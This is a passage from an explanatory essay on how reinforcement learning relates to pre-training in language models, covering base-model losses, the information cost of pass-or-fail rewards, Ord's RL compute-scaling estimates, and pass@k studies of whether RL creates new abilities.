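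OpenAI's losses, published ten months later, fit the claim for o1 and o3. The models' knowledge cutoffs suggest a looser version of it. GPT-5's knowledge runs to September 2024, months after GPT-4o's release, and GPT-5.2's runs to August 2025. OpenAI must have trained them on more text, either by continuing from the old base model or by starting again. AI Futures Project counts GPT-4.1 as a separate base model, so OpenAI also had others to choose from.

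Which version is true hardly matters for the comparison between GPT-4o and o3. Even if o3 came from a separate pre-training run that reached almost the same loss, the two base models would still be about equally strong. But the stronger claim, that only post-training improved OpenAI's models for a year and a half, depends on how much the additional text contributed.

Anthropic's three Sonnet models with nearly equal losses show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Most of their gain came with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first Claude model that could reason at length before answering. It scored 140.5, compared with 132.9 for its predecessor.

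Kourabi and Patel say that Anthropic, xAI and especially Google took a different route in the same period and gained a lot from larger pre-training. They estimate that Google used less than 5% as much compute to post-train Gemini 2.5 Pro as to pre-train it. Google's models were still competitive with OpenAI's, so a company could make up for less of one stage with more of the other, at least for a while.

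### New base models in 2026

OpenAI went back to pre-training instead of keeping its old base model and putting all its new compute into RL, which suggests that RL was not replacing pre-training. According to Kourabi and Patel, OpenAI had fixed its problems with large pre-training runs by January 2026. The new base model known as Spud followed around March, and Cotra and Denain found that OpenAI's loss began to fall about seven times faster. OpenAI then trained the new base models with RL.

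Anthropic also expanded both stages. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Fable 5.2, its models' loss fell from 0.279 to 0.237 and their AECI score rose from 140.5 to 179.4. Nobody outside the company can tell how much of that 39-point gain came from each stage, but RL clearly played a large part, since 机器之心 reports that Anthropic now runs thousands of RL environments. In the same data, an unreleased model from August 2026 had a loss of 0.238 and a score of 175.8. Fable 5.2 scored 3.6 points higher with nearly the same loss, so later training continued to matter after the base models had improved.

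In mid-2025, Interconnects predicted that developers would start new pre-training runs less often and make RL runs longer. The RL prediction has held up better. gw estimates that OpenAI followed Spud with another new base model within about six months, which is not a slow pace. Anthropic's releases from June 2026 onwards have losses of 0.250, 0.248, 0.243 and 0.237, though some of these small differences could come from further training of an existing base model.

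Pachocki expects better base models to make RL more useful. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*, reports his view that GPT-4's loss of about 0.91 was low enough for written-out reasoning to work well, which led directly to o1 and its successors, and that models gained far-reaching abilities in cybersecurity and advanced mathematics below 0.8. On this view, RL on reasoning had to wait until pre-training reached a certain level, and a lower loss lets models handle more kinds of problem.

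That agrees with the finding that a model learns nothing through RL from problems it never solves. But Pachocki matched abilities to losses after the fact. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The 2026 models had also received more RL than earlier ones, so their new abilities can't be attributed to loss alone.

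Kaplan's warning that a limit on loss would push developers towards RL implies that they could make do with smaller base models. This is compatible with Pachocki's view, because two stages can partly substitute for each other and still both be necessary, just as a factory can use more workers and fewer machines but can't run without either.

### Reinforcement learning inside pre-training

The boundary between the training stages has become harder to draw. Developers now often end pre-training with "mid-training", a period of next-token prediction on carefully selected text. Kourabi and Patel say developers record models' attempts in RL environments and use these records in mid-training for later models. OpenAI, for example, bought hundreds of mock websites on which models practise using a browser. A new base model trained on records of that practice can learn what earlier models learned through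 RL, before it has had any RL of its own.

A base model trained this way has not learned only from human writing. This makes later experiments like R1-Zero harder to interpret, because some of what RL appears to achieve from scratch may come from the base model having imitated an earlier RL-trained model. It also makes losses harder to compare, since two models can have the same loss on code after seeing very different numbers of worked solutions.

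Other researchers have applied RL to ordinary pre-training text. In *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) introduce a method called RLPT. They show a model the beginning of a passage, let it reason, and reward it if it correctly predicts the next segment. Since any text can be used this way, nobody has to write questions and answers. Continued pre-training with RLPT improved the benchmark results of Qwen3-8B-Base, a base model with 8 billion parameters, by 4.6%. When the model then went through ordinary post-training, starting from RLPT improved the results by 3.4%.

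Most of the benefit therefore survived later training, which suggests that RLPT did more than teach early what post-training teaches anyway. However, judging a segment is less certain than checking a number, because a good prediction may use different words from the original. RLPT also takes more compute, because the model writes out a line of reasoning for each prediction, while ordinary pre-training learns from every token in a single pass. Li and colleagues started from a finished base model, so RLPT came after next-token prediction and did not replace it.

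*RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) tested how much next-token prediction a model needs before RL can improve it. The researchers pre-trained a model with 1 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, a fifth of them high-quality mathematical text, and saved copies during training. They then trained each copy with RL on mathematics problems until it stopped improving. For the copy saved after 4 billion tokens, a fifth of the compute-optimal amount, RL raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from about 2% to about 18%. For copies saved at 10 billion tokens or later, RL alone did better than fine-tuning on worked solutions and about as well as fine-tuning followed by RL.

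These early gains depended on the random seed. Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some runs improved a lot and others not at all, though only their seeds differed. The 18% is the best of four such runs. Successful and failed runs had nearly identical rewards during training, which suggests that the failed ones had learned superficial patterns. On MATH, a set of harder competition problems, RL added between 5 and 10 percentage points but always did worse than fine-tuning on worked solutions, even when it started from the last copy.

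The researchers compared 5 attempts at each problem with 64 and found that both ended at similar accuracy, while 5 took less compute early in training. Making more attempts may therefore not help when a model rarely succeeds.

How much pre-training RL requires therefore depends on the task. A tiny model that has read a lot of mathematics can learn school problems through RL long before it predicts general text well. Pachocki's thresholds would then mark when a model becomes ready for particular kinds of problem, rather than a single point at which RL starts to work. The experiment also doesn't rule out changing the order of training, for example by alternating pre-training and RL, which the paper suggests as future work. But even the earliest successful run needed pre-training on billions of tokens of text first.

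### When a new method replaced the old one

DeepMind's AlphaGo, the best-known success of reinforcement learning (RL), beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. DeepMind trained it in the order now used for language models. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of strong human players from about 30 million positions, then improved through RL by playing against itself.

In October 2017, Silver and colleagues published *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. AlphaGo Zero, the program it describes, learned without human games, starting from random play. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. AlphaZero soon extended the approach to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

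AlphaGo Zero also had a better network and a better way of learning from its own search, so the 100 to 0 result doesn't isolate the effect of removing the human games. To measure that effect, the researchers trained the same network to imitate human players. This version predicted human moves better than the self-taught one, but within a day the self-taught one was the stronger player. In Go, the imitation stage had mainly saved time.

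Self-play could work without imitation because even random games produce successes to learn from, unlike random text. A program that plays itself also always faces an equally strong opponent, and a simulator can produce games quickly. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million of them in three days.

Self-play isn't always enough for other games. In 2019, DeepMind kept the imitation stage for AlphaStar, its program for StarCraft II, a war game with far more possible actions than Go. AlphaStar did much worse in tests without human games. OpenAI managed without imitation in the similarly complicated Dota 2, but its engineers used their own knowledge of the game to give the program many small rewards along the way, such as for collecting gold.

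The transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, also replaced an earlier design. Most language models before it used recurrent networks, which process one token at a time and carry forward a running summary. In 2014 researchers added attention to them, a mechanism that lets a network use any earlier token directly. In 2017 a team at Google kept the attention and removed the recurrent part. The transformer could process all the tokens in a training text at once, which suited the available chips much better.

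Developers used attention as an addition to recurrent networks for three years before the transformer replaced the recurrent component with attention. They still trained their models to predict the next token, as they had with recurrent networks.

Developers have replaced components of RL in the same way, while keeping RL as a training stage. According to Interconnects, many researchers once expected progress to come from reward models that judged each step of a solution, but simpler methods that check only the result proved more successful. GRPO removed the separate network that earlier algorithms used to estimate how well an attempt was going.

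### When to expect stacking

These cases suggest that a new method replaces an old one when it can do the same job from the same starting point. Transformers and recurrent networks both use earlier tokens to predict the next, so a developer has little reason to use both. Self-play could find good Go moves from scratch, so human games became unnecessary. Developers are more likely to stack a new method on an old one when the new method needs something that only the old one can practically supply. RL on language needs a model that already succeeds sometimes and knows facts about the world that it could not learn from a mathematics checker.

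The many examples from the history of language models are weaker evidence for this than they seem. The leading companies hire each other's researchers and copy each other's methods, so their similar choices are not independent experiments. They also already had expensive base models, and adding a training stage to one of those is cheaper and less risky than starting again. They may have added some stages more for convenience than out of necessity.

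Go also shows that a stage that improves a system can later prove unnecessary. AlphaGo used imitation, then RL, then search, and each improved on what came before, so an observer in early 2016 could reasonably have concluded that all three were needed. Nineteen months later, AlphaGo Zero outperformed it without imitating human games. A method that let models acquire general knowledge from experience alone could likewise make pre-training unnecessary, though no experiment on language so far comes close.

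A partial replacement seems more likely. In pre-training, a model gets its knowledge from human text by learning to predict the next token. RLPT keeps the text but changes how the model learns from it. If RLPT needed much less compute, developers could use it for a growing share of their training. The supply of text would still matter, though a model might learn more from each document.

It is not yet clear whether robots will also need imitation before RL. Vedder expects them to follow language models, with large-scale imitation first and RL in simulators afterwards. Robotics is closer to Go than to language in that robots have no equivalent of the web to imitate, but engineers can build simulators for them. However, a robot that moves at random will rarely fold a shirt, and Interconnects notes that the best results in complex robotics do not come from training the whole system with RL.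 If imitation remains essential even where good simulators exist, the case for stacking will extend well beyond language.

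## Estimates of what reinforcement learning costs for what it gains

The first large gains from RL on reasoning took very little compute compared with pre-training. In the autumn of 2025, Oxford researcher Toby Ord argued that such efficient gains would soon end, because a reward gives a model very little information to learn from and because scores on OpenAI's charts rise slowly as RL compute grows. If Ord is right, developers could not afford enough RL to reach transformative AI, even if RL could teach a model everything that transformative AI requires.

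### How much a model can learn from a reward

Ord made the information argument in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. In pre-training, a model learns from every token, because it is shown which of about 100,000 possible tokens comes next. Each token provides at most about 16 bits of information, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. A partly trained model can already predict much of the text, so Ord estimates about 3 bits per token for most of pre-training. OpenAI later published a loss of 0.904 for GPT-4o, which equals 1.3 bits, but it was measured on code, which is easier to predict than prose.

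In RL with a pass-or-fail check, the model finds out only one thing per attempt. If it succeeds with probability p, the result carries on average:

H(p) = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p) bits

A pass-or-fail reward carries at most 1 bit of information on average, when the model succeeds 50% of the time. At a success rate of 1%, it carries 0.01 × 6.64 + 0.99 × 0.0145, or 0.08 bits, because the model learns little from another failure. The figure is the same at 99%, so training a model to be very reliable at something it already does well is also inefficient.

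The model has to write out a whole attempt to get this information. Ord took 10,000 tokens as a reasonable length, since DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 on each AIME problem. One bit per 10,000 tokens is 0.0001 bits per token, about 30,000 times less than in pre-training. At a 1% success rate, the model gains only about 0.000008 bits per token. Longer tasks yield even less information per token. For software tasks that take a person an hour or more, Ord guessed that an attempt would need a million output tokens, so one bit per attempt would be about 3 million times less per token than in pre-training.

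The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made a related calculation that leaves out the length of the attempt. It compares how much a model learns from seeing the right answer with how much it learns from only a signal of whether its own answer was right. If the model gave the right answer a probability of p, seeing that answer provides −log₂ p bits of information.

| Chance of a right answer | Seeing the answer (bits) | Pass or fail only (bits) |
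|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 | 0.0002 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10.0 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 0.08 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 0.47 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Patel assumed that each tenfold rise in the success rate takes about the same amount of compute. A model needs four such rises to get from 1 in 100,000 to 10%, and during most of them it learns almost nothing from a pass-or-fail reward. This explains the finding that RL doesn't improve a model that never succeeds.

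These figures are upper limits, and Ord noted that a model may learn much less from either kind of training. For pre-training, 3 bits per token is a high estimate, because most of a large model's remaining loss is the constant E in the Chinchilla formula, which no model can reduce. But pre-training would have to be extremely inefficient to lose its advantage. Ord calculated that a model that learned only one bit per million tokens would finish pre-training with less than one bit of real information for every 100,000 parameters.

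### Whether the few bits are the right ones

The argument does not easily explain why RL has worked so well. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher who used to find it convincing, points out in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) that RL can noticeably improve a model in as few as ten updates, which is practically impossible in pre-training.

Millidge's speculative explanation is that a reward's few bits are all about whether the model did the task, while most of the bits in pre-training concern other things, such as the exact wording of a sentence, and are noise for the task. Millidge supports this by comparing RL with training a model to imitate its own successful attempts. Imitation gives the model something to learn from every token, yet it works less well than RL on the same kind of attempts, so the amount of information can't be what decides the result.

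DeepSeek-R1 became about as good as o1 with little information from RL. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* (May 2025) cites an estimate that R1's RL generated about 2 trillion tokens. At 10,000 tokens per attempt, that is 200 million attempts, which provide at most one bit each, or 25 megabytes in total.

Millidge still agrees with much of what Ord concluded. In Millidge's view, RL can change a model only a little, so it works when the base model is already close to doing the task. Developers use mid-training to bring the model close enough. Because the reward covers only the chosen tasks, the model gets much better at those and hardly changes elsewhere. Ord had likewise guessed that RL would improve particular skills without widening a model's range. When OpenAI scaled up pre-training, its models gained abilities that nobody had aimed for, and Ord expected RL to produce fewer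 of these.

I read the information argument as strong evidence against RL without pre-training and weak evidence against RL on a good base model.

It also can't show how fast the compute needed will grow. If RL were 30,000 times less efficient at every stage, each further gain would still need the same percentage increase in compute as before. Ord used OpenAI's charts to examine that growth.

### The o1 and o3 training charts

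When OpenAI announced o1, it published two graphs of the model's AIME score, one against RL compute and the other against inference compute. Both have logarithmic horizontal axes, on which each equal step multiplies the compute by the same factor, and both cover about a hundredfold increase. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, compared their slopes:

- 100 times more inference compute raised the score from about 20% to about 80%.
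- 100 times more RL compute raised it from about 33% to about 66%.

At the second rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 100^(60/33), or about 4,300, times more RL compute. Ord rounds this up to 10,000, the result if the RL slope is exactly half the inference slope. A chart from the launch of o3 fits 10,000 better, since the score rises from about 26% to 88% as RL compute increases 10,000-fold.

Ord's rule is therefore that RL compute has to grow by the square of the increase in inference compute that would produce the same gain. Ten times more RL compute gives about the same gain as three times more inference compute. OpenAI's other charts are consistent with this. The o3 model had about ten times as much RL as o1 and matched o1's scores with about a third of the tokens. GPT-5 needed about a third of o3's tokens on two more benchmarks, but this is weaker evidence because OpenAI hasn't said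 how much RL GPT-5 had.

Attempts get longer during RL, which could explain part of the difference in slope. If the length of each attempt grows in proportion to the number already made, 100 times more compute allows only ten times as many attempts, and so only ten times as many rewards.

Ord also argues that most of the benefit of RL comes from longer reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did only slightly better than its predecessor with answers of the same length, and most of its advantage came from writing about 30 times more. The first reasoning models may have cost only 1% more to train, but a user who wants their best results pays for the extra tokens every time.

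### The millionfold estimate

Ord then asked how much RL would match a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The answer, a millionfold increase, takes three steps:

1. Each jump from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pre-training compute. This is a rough figure but not a controversial one.
2. A hundredfold increase in training compute is worth about 1,000 times more inference. Ord took this from a 2021 study of board games by Andy Jones and a 2023 analysis by Villalobos and Atkinson. Both are older than today's reasoning models, so applying their figure to them is a guess.
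3. RL compute has to grow by the square of the increase in inference, and 1,000² is 1,000,000. This takes a slope measured on one mathematics competition, over at most four tenfold increases, and applies it to general ability over six.

Ord calls the estimate an educated guess. It is 10^(2 × 1.5 × 2), or a million, where the first 2 is the number of tenfold increases in pre-training compute, 1.5 converts these to tenfold increases in inference compute, and the last 2 converts those to tenfold increases in RL compute. Because the factors multiply in the exponent, small changes to them change the estimate greatly. If training and inference compute were equally valuable, it would fall to 10,000. If RL also had the same slope as inference, it would fall to 100, the same as for pre-training. If only the last factor changed, to 2.5, it would rise to about 30 million.

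### When more RL stops being cheap

A poor slope hardly matters while RL is a tiny part of the compute budget. If r is the ratio of RL compute to pre-training compute, a tenfold increase in RL compute multiplies total training compute by (1 + 10r)/(1 + r).

| RL compute relative to pre-training | Effect of ten times more RL on the total |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09 times |
| 10% | 1.8 times |
| 100% | 5.5 times |
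| 1,000% | 9.2 times |

Ord estimated that the compute used for RL had grown about a millionfold by November 2025, while total training compute had at most doubled. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total by almost a million. xAI trained Grok 4 on 200,000 chips, and Ord calculated that such an increase would require replacing each chip with five data centres of 200,000 chips and using five years of the world's electricity.

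Grok 4 was also the first sign that RL had reached the scale of pre-training. At its launch in July 2025, xAI showed a chart with bars of about equal size for the two stages. The chart did not make clear how xAI had measured them, and the cost estimate depends on this. Epoch AI assumes that developers get 15 to 35% of a chip's peak performance in pre-training but only 5 to 20% in RL, because generating attempts uses chips less efficiently. If the bars showed FLOP, RL may have taken about twice as much chip time as pre-training, and using ten times as much RL would multiply the combined cost of the two stages by about seven.

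Two months before that launch, Epoch AI had forecast that growth in RL compute could slow to the pace of total training compute within about a year. RL compute had grown about tenfold in the four months between o1 and o3, while the total compute of the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. R1's RL took an estimated 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about a fifth of its pre-training compute, and the largest runs took more than 10^26. At a tenfold increase every four months, RL would close that gap in about nine months.

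Tenfold growth every four months amounts to three tenfold increases a year, while fourfold growth a year amounts to 0.6 of one. If every tenfold increase brings the same gain, the slowdown would cut the rate of gains from RL compute to a fifth of what it was. A millionfold increase in compute would take ten years at the slower rate.

Epoch was less sure than this arithmetic suggests. R1 might have been a poor guide to OpenAI's spending, and NVIDIA and Microsoft had built good reasoning models with much less RL, though those models had first been trained to imitate other models' reasoning. Developers could also run out of suitable problems for RL before they ran out of chips. On the other hand, better data and algorithms might have produced most of the early progress, in which case slower growth in compute would matter less.

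### How far the slope can change

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, calls the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure thin. Ord had to read slopes from a few points on charts that mostly had no numbers on the compute axis. The slope also depends on the RL method. In a small-scale study that Epoch cites, one method improved more than twice as steeply as GRPO. OpenAI had little reason to use RL compute efficiently for o1 and o3, when RL was a small part of the total cost. Under Ord's formula, doubling the slope would reduce the millionfold estimate to a thousandfold.

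By the information argument, a developer who picks problems that the model solves half the time, instead of 1% of the time, gets 12 times as much information from each attempt. Rewards for partial success can carry more than one bit, though Ord doubts that a model could use more than a few. If better pre-training raises the success rate on a hard problem from 1% to 10%, each attempt carries about six times as much information, and RL also starts from a higher score.

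A more basic objection is that Ord's exchange rate between RL and inference applies only to problems that a model could solve with enough inference. Epoch agrees with Ord that more inference is often the cheaper choice for those problems. But RL also lets models do tasks they couldn't do before with any amount of inference, including many of METR's software tasks. Ord's exchange rate can't measure that kind of gain, and neither can a competition score that stops at 100%.

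RL may also let models benefit from more compute per task than they ever had in training. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, says that some recent models keep improving with far more. A developer would then not have to pay for training attempts as long as the longest ones users want. This makes RL more valuable but supports Ord's view that much of its benefit must be paid for each time a model is used.

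That cost may not last. Epoch estimates that the price of a given level of ability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. For example, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at about a third of the cost. At Epoch's rate, a thirtyfold increase in the cost of an answer would disappear in about two years. Epoch warns that small, cheap models tend to look better on benchmarks than they are in practice, and the newest abilities would still be expensive at first.

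### Ord's forecast and the models of 2026

In November 2025, Ord expected that 10 or 100 times more RL might bring "another jump or two" in reasoning beyond GPT-5, and that cheap scaling would then end. Progress in 2026 was faster than that forecast suggests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning on unfamiliar puzzles.

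On Anthropic's AECI index, o3 scored 6.5 points more than o1 with about ten times as much RL. If GPT-5 was one such jump above o3, two more jumps would have brought the best models to about 168, but Fable 5.2 scored 179. This comparison is crude because each jump may not add the same number of points, and it doesn't refute Ord's slope. Base models also improved a lot in 2026, and OpenAI attributes Astra to work on both pre-training and RL. Ord's premise that pre-training had stalled for good turned out to be wrong.

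Ord was closer to the truth about RL becoming expensive. The coding company Cursor said its Composer 1.5 model took more compute for RL than for pre-training its base model, according to *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a post on Digital Applied's marketing blog. The tasks also cost money, and Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on RL environments in a year. In his November 2026 talk *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert compared the position of outside researchers with early 2023, when pre-training was becoming too expensive for them.

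Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train is harder to fit with Ord's picture. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports that the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish later clarified that the figure includes RL. Even if RL had used all of that compute, it would be less than 170 times the estimate for R1. By Ord's rule, a 170-fold increase in RL is worth about 13 times more inference. Some of these models advanced the frontier, so Anthropic must have got much more out of each unit of compute than the o1 and o3 charts would predict, whether in pre-training, RL or both. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish credits better algorithms for much of the recent improvement.

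The statement covers most, but not all, of the Claude models. In a reply to backslashN, the forum user Vladimir Nesov noted that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could therefore have used more. Ord's slope could still hold for those two if Anthropic paid for much larger runs to reach their level.

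## Tests of whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities

Even cheap RL would be a poor route to transformative AI if it could only make a model more consistent at tasks its base model can already do sometimes. Pre-training would then limit what a model could do, and more RL would only bring it closer to that limit. Shen and colleagues point out that developers have more reason to spend their compute on RL if it can create abilities that the base model lacks. To test this, most studies give a model many attempts at the same problems before and after RL and compare the results.

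### How pass@k works

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p and its attempts are independent, *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) gives the formula as:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a base model solves a problem 2% of the time, its pass@1 is 2%. The chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.98^100, or 13%, so its pass@100 is 87%. If RL then raises pass@1 to 80%, users would see a huge improvement, but the base model already had an 80% chance of solving the problem at least once in 80 attempts. RL may only have made an existing solution more likely, without teaching the model anything new.

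Researchers average pass@k over the problems in a benchmark. RL can raise that average at k = 1 while lowering it at large k. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 10% of the time. After RL, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Pass@1 rises from 10% to 45%, but pass@100 falls from almost 100% to 50%.

### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found roughly this pattern. For mathematics, they compared Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with RL-trained versions of the same models. They made similar comparisons for programming and for questions about images. The largest k was between 128 and 1,024, depending on the benchmark.

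The RL-trained models were well ahead when given one attempt, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about nine percentage points higher than its RL-trained counterpart with 128 attempts.

RL-trained models also solved very few problems that their base models didn't. Given many attempts, a base model with 7 billion parameters solved 23 of the 30 problems from the 2024 AIME. Its RL-trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a sample of programming problems, the RL-trained model solved 20, and the model it started from also solved 19 of those.

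More training widened the gap with the base model. Between steps 150 and 450 of one run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 on held-out problems fell from 68.3% to 63.9%, compared with 69.1% for the base model. By contrast, a model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's solutions scored higher than its base model at every k, so pass@k can detect new abilities.

The evidence that RL added little is stronger than the evidence that it took abilities away. When Yue and colleagues compared six RL algorithms, pass@256 on the held-out problems ranged from 67.0% to 69.7%, almost the same as the base model's 69.1%. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, all six slightly beat the base model at pass@256. These scores hardly moved even though single-attempt scores had more than doubled on both sets.

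### Lucky guesses

At large k, a model can get credit for guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 blind guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) argues that pass@k therefore fails to separate ability from chance, especially when answers are short numbers. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends keeping k between 2 and 32.

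*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used another model to check the reasoning behind each correct answer, to exclude lucky ones. It compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by DAPO, a variant of GRPO. The base model caught up as before when only final answers counted. When the reasoning also had to be correct, the RL-trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every k up to 1,024. The 2025 result is more convincing because that competition took place after the base model's training data ended. RL made less difference on two easier benchmarks and brought no improvement on Minerva.

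The checker, a model with 8 billion parameters, made mistakes. Yue and colleagues had checked some reasoning by hand and found fewer lucky answers. On the hardest grade-school problems it solved, the base model had at least one sound derivation for 24 of 25, compared with 23 of 25 for the RL-trained model. They also saw base models catch up in programming, where a program has to pass every test and guessing rarely works. Lucky guesses probably explain some of the catching up on AIME, but they can't explain all of it.

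Results also vary with the task. *INFUSER* (2026) describes a self-training method that kept an 8-billion-parameter model ahead of its base model on four mathematics benchmarks at every k up to 128. But on a test of general reasoning, the base model caught up at k = 4.

Pass@k is a poor measure of usefulness, whatever it shows about new abilities. A thousand attempts help only someone who can tell which one is right, and generating them costs a thousand times as much as generating one. RL that only raised the success rate of a single attempt from 2% to 80% would have great economic value, even if it created no new abilities.

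### Much longer training

Researchers at NVIDIA suspected that earlier experiments had stopped too soon and covered too few subjects. For ProRL (2025), they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer, using a version of GRPO designed to keep it exploring. They concluded that RL can extend a model's abilities, particularly on tasks where the starting model does poorly. According to Wen and colleagues, the NVIDIA researchers also acknowledged some loss in pass@k.

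Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, retested ProRL's models with up to 16,384 attempts per question. Four of the researchers had also worked on ProRL, so they had no obvious motive to find fault with it. Of 3,404 questions, the second version of the ProRL model and its starting model both solved 2,388, and neither solved 793. The ProRL model alone solved 48, and the starting model alone solved 175.

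They also compared the models on a separate collection of puzzles, where the results varied widely:

- On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, ProRL raised the single-attempt score from 12% to 96%, but both models reached 100% with 2,048 attempts.
- On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, ProRL led by 28% to 4% with one attempt and trailed by 30% to 40% with 1,024.
- On three other kinds of puzzle, ProRL was still ahead at the largest number of attempts tested.

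The starting model often reached the right answer but wrote it in a format that the checker rejected. ProRL had been trained on puzzles from the same collection, so it used the accepted format. Wu and colleagues clarified the instructions and accepted more formats. Without such corrections, learning the format can look like learning to solve the puzzle. The starting model had also been trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, which gave it some of the benefits of that model's RL and left less for ProRL to add.

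Further training does not have to narrow what a model can solve. Wu and colleagues trained one base model on the same problem set, once with RL and once with fine-tuning. With one attempt per problem on Minerva, the RL model scored 40.8% and the fine-tuned model 36.0%. With 256 attempts, the fine-tuned model reached 66.9%, above the base model's 63.2%, while the RL model reached only 55.2%.

### Combining known skills

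Wu and colleagues suggest that ProRL may have stayed ahead on some puzzles because it had learned to combine steps the starting model could already do, though not reliably. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested this idea with invented functions that transform strings of letters. One might reverse a string, for example, and another might shift each letter along the alphabet. A model first learned the individual functions and was then trained with RL on problems that combined two of them.

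Yuan and colleagues found that a model trained with RL on combinations of functions learned to solve combinations it had not seen, including chains of more than two functions. The skill also carried over to a different task, provided the model already knew that task's basic operations. Next-token training on the same data had none of these effects. The RL training problems had to include combinations, because RL on single functions did not teach the model to combine them.

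That condition explains some apparently contrary results. *OMEGA* (2025) found that RL on separate mathematical skills rarely helped with problems that combined them, and *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) concludes that practising skills separately may not be enough. In *Composition-RL* (2026), models trained on pairs of linked mathematics problems were tested on chains of three. A model with 4 billion parameters scored 69%, compared with 40% after ordinary RL, and one with 30 billion scored 78%, compared with 58%. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) found that RL on a number puzzle carried over to larger puzzles and to solutions with an unfamiliar structure.

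Other experiments found that RL could not teach a model to combine skills from scratch. In *Select and Improve* (2026), RL extended a model's skill to chains of three to five arithmetic problems only if earlier fine-tuning had included chains of two. Without those examples, RL brought no improvement, even though the model could do each part. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that a model trained with RL alone stayed below 3% on chains of four string functions. Training first on worked examples of combinations brought the model to about 40%, and RL then raised it to about 50%.

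The length of the first practice problems may account for much of the disagreement. A model that gets each step right 30% of the time completes two steps in 9% of its attempts and four steps in under 1%. Yuan and colleagues started with two-step problems, so their model probably succeeded often enough to earn rewards. The two experiments in which RL failed started with longer chains. This fits the earlier finding that RL reinforces only attempts that succeed, but it suggests that developers can train models to solve long chains by starting with short ones.

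### From no successes to nearly all

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) chose problems that their starting model never solved. They adapted Manufactoria, an old computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by their coloured tape, and invented a programming language for it that no model could have seen in pre-training. On one family of puzzles, a 4-billion-parameter model solved none of 100 test problems, with 128 attempts at each.

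Ordinary pass-or-fail RL failed because every attempt earned zero. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test case a program passed. The score soon levelled off with fewer than one program in 10,000 fully correct, but this gave pass-or-fail RL some successes to reward. When they switched back to pass-or-fail rewards, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then suddenly rose to nearly 100%. A researcher who had stopped after 400 steps would have concluded that RL could not teach the task.

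Even partial credit never led to a full solution on a harder family of puzzles. Practice on easier puzzles could replace partial credit, but only if those puzzles required similar reasoning.

Sun and colleagues also trained the model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. After RL, it solved 60 to 70% of problems that combined features it had practised separately, such as a moving box and gravity, compared with almost none before. This was a better result than OMEGA found for combining skills in mathematics, perhaps because parts of a program are easier to join than steps of a mathematical argument. The model still scored near zero when a problem needed a different kind of solution, such as recognising that a ball's path repeats exactly, and OMEGA found much the same in mathematics.

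Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) addressed the objection that an apparently new ability might have been in the pre-training data. They pre-trained a model entirely on simple chains of symbol changes, so they knew everything it had seen, and then used RL that rewarded only correct final answers. After RL, the model solved held-out problems that the pre-trained model rarely solved even with many more attempts. Fine-tuning the model on its own successful attempts helped at first, but the gains then levelled off.

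### When an ability counts as new

In the strictest sense, RL can never make a language model produce something that was impossible before. A base model gives every token some probability, however small, so given enough attempts it would write any solution by chance. Yue and colleagues accept this and argue for testing whether the base model succeeds within a realistic number of attempts.

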